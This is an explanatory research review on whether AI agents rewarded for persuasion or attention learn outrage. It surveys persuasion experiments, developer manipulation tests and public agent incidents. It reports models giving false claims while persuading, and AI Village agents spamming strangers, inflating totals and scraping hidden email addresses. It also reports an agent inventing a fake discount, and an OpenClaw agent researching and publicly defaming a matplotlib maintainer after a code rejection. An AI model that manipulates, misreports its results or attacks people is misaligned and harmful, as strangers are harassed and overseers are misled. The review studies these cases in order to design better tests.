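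Meta's chatbot and El and Zou's campaign writers differ in model, task and audience, so comparing them cannot show how much the setting matters. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same drafts, one using private ratings and the other using public shares.

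## What happens when models are rewarded for persuading

When researchers instruct or reward language models to change people's minds, the models are most persuasive when they supply many facts, some of them false. Few of these experiments measured anger, but they give little reason to think it is the best way to persuade one person in a private conversation. Anger may be more useful for getting people who already agree with an agent to act, though the evidence is mixed.

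### Training a model to change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, across 707 issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

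The researchers also tried two ways to make the models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method uses opinion change as the reward, but only to choose among drafts, so it doesn't change the chatbot's weights.

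Selection made two open Llama models more persuasive by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Imitation produced no detectable gain. Some conversations may have succeeded only because the participant was easy to convince, and a model would learn little from copying those.

Using a reward model to select among drafts added only about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may be too similar for selection to make much difference. If all the drafts were calm, selection could not make the output much angrier either.

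### Many facts, some of them false

In each conversation, the model also followed one of eight instructions. Seven described an approach: give facts and evidence, tell stories, listen before arguing, point out that other people agree, appeal to the listener's moral values, borrow techniques from parliamentary debates, or use any mixture of these. The eighth was only to be as persuasive as it could.

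The instruction to give facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values or to listen first did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener's age, politics and stated views added less than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used software to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. When they compared the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions they tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

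The software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to give facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, the chatbot made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

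The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Errors may become more common when a model produces many claims quickly.

These results count against the prediction that any reward for public impact will teach outrage. If the residents' group rewarded its agent for changing minds about the lead pipes, the agent might learn to give residents test results, repair costs and health statistics, and to invent some of them. The harm would be a confident, polite campaign full of errors. El and Zou's experiment with simulated voters produced some of both harms, with small increases in populism and made-up figures.

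However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not report any measure of tone, anger or moral emotion, and checkable claims can also provoke outrage, such as the claim that the council knew about the lead for six years. If the persuasive replies contained more claims like this, outrage would have risen with the number of claims. The reward model also selected only among drafts written under the same instruction, so it could not have replaced facts with a different approach.

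Most public posts are not conversations. Participants who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted their views by roughly 7 points. Conversations were more persuasive than the messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

### Champions, canvassers and short messages

Comparing models with human experts can help test whether the volume of facts matters more than skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

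The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the models. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. These debaters then used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Much of the difference came from speed and length. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

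Listeners were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when few of the partner's claims were false as when many were. An agent rewarded for persuasion would therefore seldom lose reward for an error.

The researchers checked the persuaders' wording for conviction but not for anger. The models used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for this did not reduce the models' advantage. Listeners also rated how empathetic their partner seemed, but those ratings are weak evidence of whether the partner expressed anger at a third party.

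A short public post has no room for 37 claims, so an agent that works through such posts loses much of what makes models persuasive in conversation. Accusations can be very short, so anger might be more persuasive relative to facts in posts than in long chats, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

An agent rewarded as soon as a conversation ends is rewarded for persuasion that mostly fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

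### When nobody has asked for an argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who first used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips.

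For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a scale combining three questions showed a small effect.

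One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

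Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues did not report any measure of the chatbot's tone or of moral emotion, so their results cannot show whether an angrier chatbot would have done better or worse.

This experiment shows how much persuasion depends on getting people to listen, and outrage may be more useful for that than for changing their minds. Suppose the residents' group rewards its agent for the total change in opinion (the number of readers times the average change per reader). If an angry post reaches 15% more people than a sober one, it earns more reward unless it is at least 13% less persuasive per reader (1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13). An agent could learn to write angry posts even if they persuade each reader less.

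The calculation assumes that the extra readers are as easy to persuade as the others, which would be false if most of them already agreed with the post.

### Getting supporters to act

Campaigns are often less concerned with changing minds than with getting their supporters to act. Researchers call this mobilisation, and the tactics that work for it seem to differ from those that work for persuasion.

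Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A short conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed people's minds and how many signatures it won.

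Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

The second experiment compared eight instructions, one of which told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice. The most successful instruction let the model combine all the approaches and raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points. The outrage instruction ranked below the top three and above giving facts, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

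An appeal that includes outrage can therefore get people to act, but the other approaches worked about as well or slightly better, so rewarding an agent for signatures would do little to favor outrage. But the instruction combined outrage with empathy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also didn't test what happens when people take sides in public, because each participant was alone with a chatbot.

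Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern with donations when they compared AI with human experts. They gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 described what each gift would achieve and raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

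Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including how strongly it stirred their emotions. The researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The ratings also do not separate anger from other emotions.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured the tone of appeals short enough for a social media post. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among them. In the first, posts by GPT-4.5 received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for posts by academically trained writers. In the second, the human writers were ordinary people competing for a prize, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%.

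GPT-4.5's posts used more positive and more moral language than the human ones, but did not differ significantly in negative tone. This suggests that a model can appeal to morality without expressing anger. The comparison does not show that the positive tone caused the donations, since the model's posts also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Cancer also has no obvious person to blame, while an appeal about the lead pipes could blame a councillor.

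Petitions shared on social media come closer to mobilising a crowd. For *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) collected 1.29 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. They detected outrage with Brady and colleagues' software and compared it with three other kinds of language. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

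| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | No clear change |
| Agency (goals and action) | No clear change | −3% | +12% |
| Group identity ("we", "us") | No clear change | +3% | +10% |
| Kindness and helping | No clear change | No clear change | +16% |

Outrage may still have helped indirectly, because petitions that people reposted more also got more signatures. Leach and colleagues separated this indirect path from the direct one. Outrage was associated with about 3% more signatures through extra reposts, but with about 2% fewer among petitions with the same number of reposts, so the two roughly cancel out.

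These are correlations, although the pattern changed little after the researchers accounted for what each petition said. Florida International University reports a similar result from an older study of 45,377 Change.org petitions, in which those in the bottom quarter for signatures used many more moral terms. However, moral terms are a broader category than outrage.

If these patterns are causal, an agent could write differently depending on whether it is rewarded for reposts or signatures, both of which are easy to count. To get reposts, it might write "Shame on the councillor who let our children drink this." To get signatures, it might write "We can get these pipes replaced if enough of us sign before Tuesday."

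Anger may matter more for actions that demand more than signing a petition. Leach and colleagues cite earlier research that links anger at injustice to joining protests, which takes more time and is public. None of the experiments with AI-written messages described here tested whether people would join a protest or take any other public action, so they leave out the setting where anger seems most likely to help.

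### What developers test

AI companies have run their own tests of persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Google DeepMind used on its Gemini 3 Pro model. In it, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first read information cards that favoured a particular choice. The second talked with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one choice but was not told to manipulate anyone. The third talked with a model that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics.

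The test produces two kinds of score:

- **Efficacy** is how often people changed their beliefs or agreed to act, compared with those who read the cards. In the policy test, the actions were signing a petition and donating part of a bonus.
- **Propensity** is how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means treating a group as outsiders and speaking ill of them.

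Othering and maligning, the tactic closest to outrage, was among the three most common in the policy conversations. The model used at least one of the eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

The extra manipulation had no clear benefit. In the policy test, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Instructions to manipulate did help on some measures in the investment and health tests. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how well they work, so developers need to measure both.

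Google DeepMind published earlier results from this test in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities call for extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

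By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, in April 2025. In one earlier test, models had written replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and evaluators compared the replies with human ones. OpenAI said it would now handle the risk of persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

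In April 2024, Anthropic published a test that measured how much people's stated agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument by a person or a Claude model. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

In all three tests, the score depends on what one reader or listener thinks. Nobody can share the message, argue with it in public or see that their friends approved of it. A post that persuades nobody but starts a furious argument would get a low score, yet posts like that are the main worry when an agent is rewarded for attention.

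The tests also measure a model at one moment. In Google DeepMind's test, the model does not learn which replies worked and then try again with a new group. A low rate of othering and maligning before deployment would therefore be weak evidence that the rate would stay low after months of feedback.

Counting manipulative tactics is more informative than measuring opinion change alone, but Google DeepMind's eight tactics do not include outrage as such. An accurate post that blames a named official in civil language might contain none of them. Simulated listeners are also a poor substitute for real people. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the models used manipulative tactics more often than they had with real people.

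### A test that would fill the gap

A better test would train copies of one model on the reactions of real people who can see and respond to one another. Researchers could recruit several thousand volunteers to use a small social network for eight weeks, with posts about public issues on which they disagree. The copies would start out identical and differ only in what earns a reward:

| Copy | What makes a draft win |
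|---|---|
| Attention | More shares and replies |
| Persuasion | More change in readers' opinions, compared with people who did not see the post |
| Action | More petition signatures |
| Random | A coin toss |

Each week, every copy would write two drafts of each post. The researchers would show the drafts to similar groups of readers and fine-tune the copy on the winners. Unlike El and Zou's experiment, this one would control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, by including a copy trained on drafts chosen by coin toss.

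To test whether models learn to use attacks because the setting is public, the researchers could run the experiment twice. In one version, people would see which posts their friends share and what their friends write in reply. In the other, they would read the same kinds of posts alone and respond privately.

Raters would then score each post for outrage, using Brady and colleagues' three-part definition, without knowing which copy wrote it. They would score insults, factual claims and false claims separately, and read whole exchanges to see whether disputes escalate.

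Researchers would need to run several rounds. Suppose 10% of the first drafts express outrage, and when readers compare an outraged draft with one that isn't, they prefer the outraged one 55% of the time. Under the selection formula given earlier, one round raises the share of outraged drafts only to 10.9%, a change researchers would probably miss. Eight rounds raise it to about 19%. With roughly 240 posts from each copy, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 19%. They would also need to repeat the whole training process several times, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

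The comparison between copies would show which reward matters:

- If only the attention copy becomes angrier, the reward for attention is the likely cause.
- If the persuasion copy becomes angrier too, then outrage also helps to change minds, at least in short posts.
- If all four copies change equally, the cause is probably fine-tuning itself.
- If none becomes angrier but the persuasion copy makes more false claims, the results would match those from private conversations.

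The researchers would need to protect the people involved, for example by telling volunteers that AI writes some of the posts, keeping private individuals out of the subject matter and stopping any copy that begins to make threats. These precautions would make the network calmer than a real platform, and people who know they are in a study may avoid fights they would join elsewhere. A finding of no change would therefore be weaker evidence than a finding that outrage grew.

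## What agents with public tasks have done

In documented cases, agents working in public have sent a lot of spam and made some false claims, but they have seldom used outrage. The clearest exception came in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nobody seems to have been rewarding that agent for attention, so an agent can apparently attack a stranger without first learning that outrage is rewarded.

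### Inside AI Village

AI Village, which gives agents their own computers and a shared chat, began in April 2025 with four agents that ran for about two hours a day. It later grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account in Asterisk. The organisers set a goal, usually for one to three weeks, and then mostly leave the agents to work.

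The agents run on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they keep notes from one session to the next. The organisers' accounts don't mention retraining any model on the results. An agent in the Village could therefore learn from its notes, or from what people tell it, that a tactic works, but it probably couldn't learn this through training.

The records vary in quality. The organisers publish their instructions to the agents and write some reviews themselves, but a Claude model writes the detailed history of each goal, with a warning that it may contain errors. For example, the history of the merchandise contest places one event on Day 109, although the contest ended on Day 105.

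| Goal | What counted as success | Main tactics | Result | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, spring 2025 | Money for charity | Tweets, a press release, forum posts | $1,984 | Organisers, with details from a model |
| Merchandise contest, summer 2025 | Profit | More than 25 promotional articles, low prices | Winner made $126 | Mostly a model |
| Acts of kindness, December 2025 | Acts that recipients confirmed they appreciated | Hundreds of unsolicited emails | One warm reply and several complaints | Mostly a model |
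| Fundraiser, April 2026 | Money for charity | Websites, videos, games, posts to other agents | $510 | Organisers, with details from a model |
| YouTube channels, May 2026 | Quality, with 1–10 videos per channel | Up to ten uploads on the first day | An organiser limited uploads to one a day | Mostly a model |

### Two fundraisers

In the first fundraiser, the agents had to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, which the organisers wrote, reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page, tweeted regularly, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit by commenting on other people's posts, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

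According to AI Digest's model-written history, *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, the tweets that did best were jokes. One series, "Mosquito Executives", showed the bosses of a mosquito company panicking because donations to prevent malaria were ruining their business. The history gives no figures for these tweets, so it can't show how much better they did or whether Claude wrote more of them because people liked them.

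A year later, more capable models raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the earlier total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to a smaller audience. In 2025, most of the money came from people who followed the project, who could talk to the agents. By 2026, the organisers had closed the chat to visitors, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Because the audience changed along with the models, the two totals are weak evidence of which tactics raise money.

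The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other agents. They had some reason to, since a human supporter had suggested asking agents to "tell your human to donate". But they mostly produced spam that few possible donors would see. Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents.

Some of the appeals pressured readers. In *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, posted on 10 April 2026, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) told readers they had an hour and a half left to help the team reach $250. The deadline may have been genuine at the time, but the campaign was still collecting money more than a week later. The agent also claimed that the team had beaten the previous year's total, which it put at $232. This was false, because the agents had taken that figure from one fundraising page and missed most of the money. An organiser corrected them a few days later.

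Tekofsky reports the closest thing to an inflammatory tactic in the accounts of either fundraiser. On an agent message board modelled on 4chan, a forum known for abuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 addressed anyone who wanted to "put a human life ahead of the pronoun debate". The line uses a bitter political argument to get attention and implies that people arguing about pronouns care too little about human lives. Tekofsky doesn't report that it brought in any donations, and the board's tone may have prompted it.

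The organisers also limited what the agents could try. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), one agent describes a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans, and the organisers had added a tool for requesting exceptions. These rules partly explain the lack of angry messages to strangers.

### A contest for profit

In the merchandise contest, four agents each had to open a shop, and the one that made the most profit would win. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another model-written history, reports that Claude Opus 4 found a website where it could publish articles without verifying an email address, and published more than 25 there. The headlines became more urgent as the contest went on, and one advertised a "mystery discount" that "Could End ANY Second!"

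Opus claimed that some customers were getting 38.5% off. A competing agent, OpenAI's o3, went through the checkout and published an article explaining that the discount did not exist. Opus then presented the article as part of the mystery. Competition gave Opus a reason to exaggerate and o3 a reason to expose it, but being exposed doesn't seem to have hurt Opus.

Opus finished with 40 orders and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 8. The other two sold nothing, and Gemini never managed to list a product. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* points out that people who watched the Village were often its customers. They may have bought stickers because they had watched Opus struggle for days to open its shop, rather than because of the articles.

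The false urgency resembles the misrepresentation in El and Zou's sales pitches. Nothing in the history suggests that Opus attacked anyone to sell more. It did pose as a "dark overlord" for several days, but a viewer had suggested the character, and Opus dropped it when an organiser asked it to.

### When agents count the wrong thing

In December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes the full instruction and an account of the week written by a model.

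The agents began sending thank-you emails to programmers they had never met. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day. When a programmer's profile hid their email address, Claude Opus found it by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of their code changes. The agents checked that each message had gone out and then added it to their total, which reached 157 by Christmas Day. Only one recipient, who ran a chair-caning business, had sent a clearly positive reply, so the score under the organisers' rule was about one.

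Several recipients objected. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied only "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked the agents to tell the whole Village that spam is not kindness. The organisers then banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not written to them first, and the agents complied.

Simon Willison, a software developer who investigated the incident, reported that a thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, also started discussions on two programming forums. The agents had annoyed strangers with entirely friendly messages. If the agents had been rewarded for replies or mentions, these complaints would have counted as success, and further training could have taught the agents to send more such messages.

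The YouTube goal went wrong in a similar way. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reproduces the organisers' instruction, which asked for quality instead of quantity, said the goal was not about promotion, and allowed one to ten videos per channel. According to the model-written account, several agents uploaded ten videos on the first day and congratulated one another on reaching the maximum.

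An organiser told them that this was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about" and limited them to one upload a day. Some agents then reviewed each other's videos scene by scene, and the quality improved. But the same history lists more than forty videos from one agent by the fifth day, so either that agent ignored the limit or the history is wrong.

Nobody had offered these agents a reward for views. They probably focused on quantity because uploads, like sent emails, are easier to measure than appreciation or quality. An agent can therefore flood the public with poor material even if its operator never rewards attention.

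Much of this material was also inaccurate. Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* concludes that most of these emails contained factual errors, invented details or possibly lies. The organisers avoid calling any particular statement a lie because they can't tell what the model intended.

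### What made the agents change course

Complaints and instructions changed the agents' tactics more than a lack of replies did. During the week of kindness, three days with almost no replies led them to send more emails, and they stopped only after the complaints and the organisers' ban. Earlier that autumn, agents trying to reduce global poverty had emailed more than 50 charities and received no replies, according to the model-written timeline published by AI Digest. In their next project, a daily puzzle game, they sent more than 120 marketing emails.

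The second fundraiser followed the same pattern. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which was written by a model, describes how the agents moved from posting on agents' websites to addressing people after someone criticised the spam. The agents also changed their thank-you letter generator after a supporter complained that it felt like lying, because the agents hadn't written the letters.

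None of these accounts describes an agent comparing the results of its posts and choosing the style that did best. They do describe agents repeating a tactic that was getting no visible response. AI Village therefore provides little evidence that agents learn public tactics, including outrage, from results.

It is also a mild test, because malaria and emergency medicine have no local official to blame, most of the donors already liked the agents, and the organisers usually stepped in within days. An agent campaigning to replace a town's lead pipes would have a councillor to accuse and opponents to argue with. Its operators might also leave an angry post up if people were sharing it.

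### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

The matplotlib case involved an opponent and much less supervision. Volunteers maintain this charting library, which people download about 130 million times a month. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Events unfolded in this order, according to the agent's posts and Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*:

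1. **The code.** On 10 February 2026, the agent submitted a change that replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places.
2. **The rejection.** Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project requires a human who understands each change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.
3. **The research.** The agent searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted changes that also made the software faster. It then looked for personal information about him elsewhere online.
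4. **The attack.** It published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and of protecting "his little fiefdom". It posted a link to the attack under the rejected code.
5. **The apology.** The agent later apologised in the same discussion and in a new post. It went on submitting code to other projects, and the attack stayed online.

The post fits the three-part definition of outrage given earlier. It describes a moral wrong (discrimination against AI), uses angry language and blames a named person. It also clearly escalated a disagreement over who may submit code into an attack on someone's character.

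Parts of it were false or misleading. Shambaugh found invented details presented as fact. The agent also complained that he had merged his own 25% speed improvement while rejecting its 36% one, but Shambaugh had found and measured the 36% improvement himself before the agent arrived. A saved copy of the request, Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, shows that the agent took the 36% figure from the project's own description of the task.

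The agent then wrote up the conflict as a work report, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The report has a heading for the "counterattack", followed by a list of lessons that includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The next steps it listed included watching whether Shambaugh responded and possibly appealing to the other maintainers. The agent recorded these lessons within hours of the attack, before it could have known whether the attack would help.

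### The operator and the personality file

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs, and to blog often about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

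The operator's instructions were usually five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional" and left the agent running. The operator's apology to Shambaugh was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

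At the start of each session, OpenClaw agents read SOUL.md, a file that describes their personality. The operator's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary", along with a warning not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. An agent with these instructions could easily treat a routine rejection as bullying.

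But the file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole" and recommended "Charm over cruelty". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, as it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the attack or how much safety training that model had.

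The file may have changed over time, because it included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh says the operator may have written most of the file, since several lines contain human-looking mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Alternatively, the agent may have made its own personality more combative through repeated edits, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

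The instruction to blog may have mattered as much as the personality, because an agent that regularly publishes accounts of its work and its obstacles already has a place to publish a grievance. If the residents' group gave its agent a blog, a similar file and no reviewer, the agent could write the same kind of post after a councillor refused to answer an email.

### Whether the agent acted alone

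Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations and listed the evidence for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It was active for 59 hours without a long break. It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. The agent and the operator both reported that guidance came only afterwards. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. |
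| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and may have invented the file. They could have sent instructions at any point, and no public log would show it. Hype about OpenClaw gave them a reason to pretend. |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before. An early study attributed about 54% of activity on Moltbook to humans posing as agents. |

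The agent's activity record is strong evidence against the third explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. A person typing everything by hand could hardly have kept up that schedule.

It is much weaker evidence against the second. An operator could have typed "write a blog post about this guy" in a few seconds and left the agent to do the rest, and the public record would look the same. In a later interview with Actuarial Review, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh acknowledged that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post on its own, but noted that prompting one to do so would be trivial.

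Choosing between the first two explanations therefore depends largely on the operator's own account and on what a troll would probably have done. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, but nobody can check it without the operator's private logs.

Even if the agent did act alone, there is no sign that it learned to attack from experience. Nobody has found evidence that it was rewarded for attention or that an earlier attack had succeeded. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, a newsletter on open-source security, estimates from the agent's website that it attacked within four days of being deployed, which left little time to learn from its own results. Of the four routes by which an agent could come to use outrage, the best fit is a persona that draws on habits the model learned from human writing, which includes many angry posts about gatekeepers.

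By February 2026, people had installed software of this kind on hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Shambaugh, and maintainers were rejecting many agents' code. Most of those agents presumably didn't retaliate. Researchers could estimate how often agents do by giving hundreds of copies of an agent the same rejection on a private copy of the website. They could also remove "Don't stand down" from half of the personality files to measure how much that line affects the rate.

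### What the attack gained

The attack failed at its stated task of getting the maintainers to accept the code. After further discussion, they decided that the improvement varied too much between machines to be worth making for anyone. The agent's account went quiet within a few weeks, after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

The attack drew a great deal of attention. The story spread on Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and several news outlets covered it. Within two hours of the story taking off, someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This attention would have strongly encouraged an agent rewarded for views or mentions to attack someone again.

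It also won some sympathy. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post instead of to his reply or the full discussion. This is one person's impression of comments about himself, and some of those commenters probably already disliked gatekeeping or supported AI contributors. But the pattern is plausible, because people who saw only the accusation had no way of knowing that the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners.

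A reward for visibility would therefore have reinforced the post, a reward for task success would have penalised it, and the effect of a reward for persuasion would have depended on which readers the operator counted. All the audience feedback arrived after the agent had acted, and its later behaviour doesn't suggest that it learned to seek more. It apologised and, in a somewhat confused comment, reported new guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. As in AI Village, criticism and an instruction seem to have influenced the agent more than the size of the audience did.

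A second attack would probably get less attention. Much of the coverage was about the novelty of an AI agent attacking someone by name, and Shambaugh's own account attracted many of the readers. Ars Technica, a technology news site, accidentally added to the story by publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article.

### Later cases of harassment

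Other agents have continued to burden volunteers, mainly by sending them so many submissions. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, March 2026) described poor AI-generated submissions to the most popular projects. Maintainers of smaller projects, who have less help, feared they would be next. The article's example of an agent that responded badly to rejection was the one that attacked Shambaugh.

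The number of attacks like that one is unknown. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the matplotlib case as an attack the agent "allegedly" made. On 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

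Only the unintentional cases could be evidence that agents learn hostility from their results. Investigators would need the agent's instructions, its notes and the figures it saw to recognise such learning, and operators seldom publish these.

### Simulated crises

Language models have escalated far more in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented countries and choose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often unpredictably. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers, and the models used nuclear weapons in most of the games.

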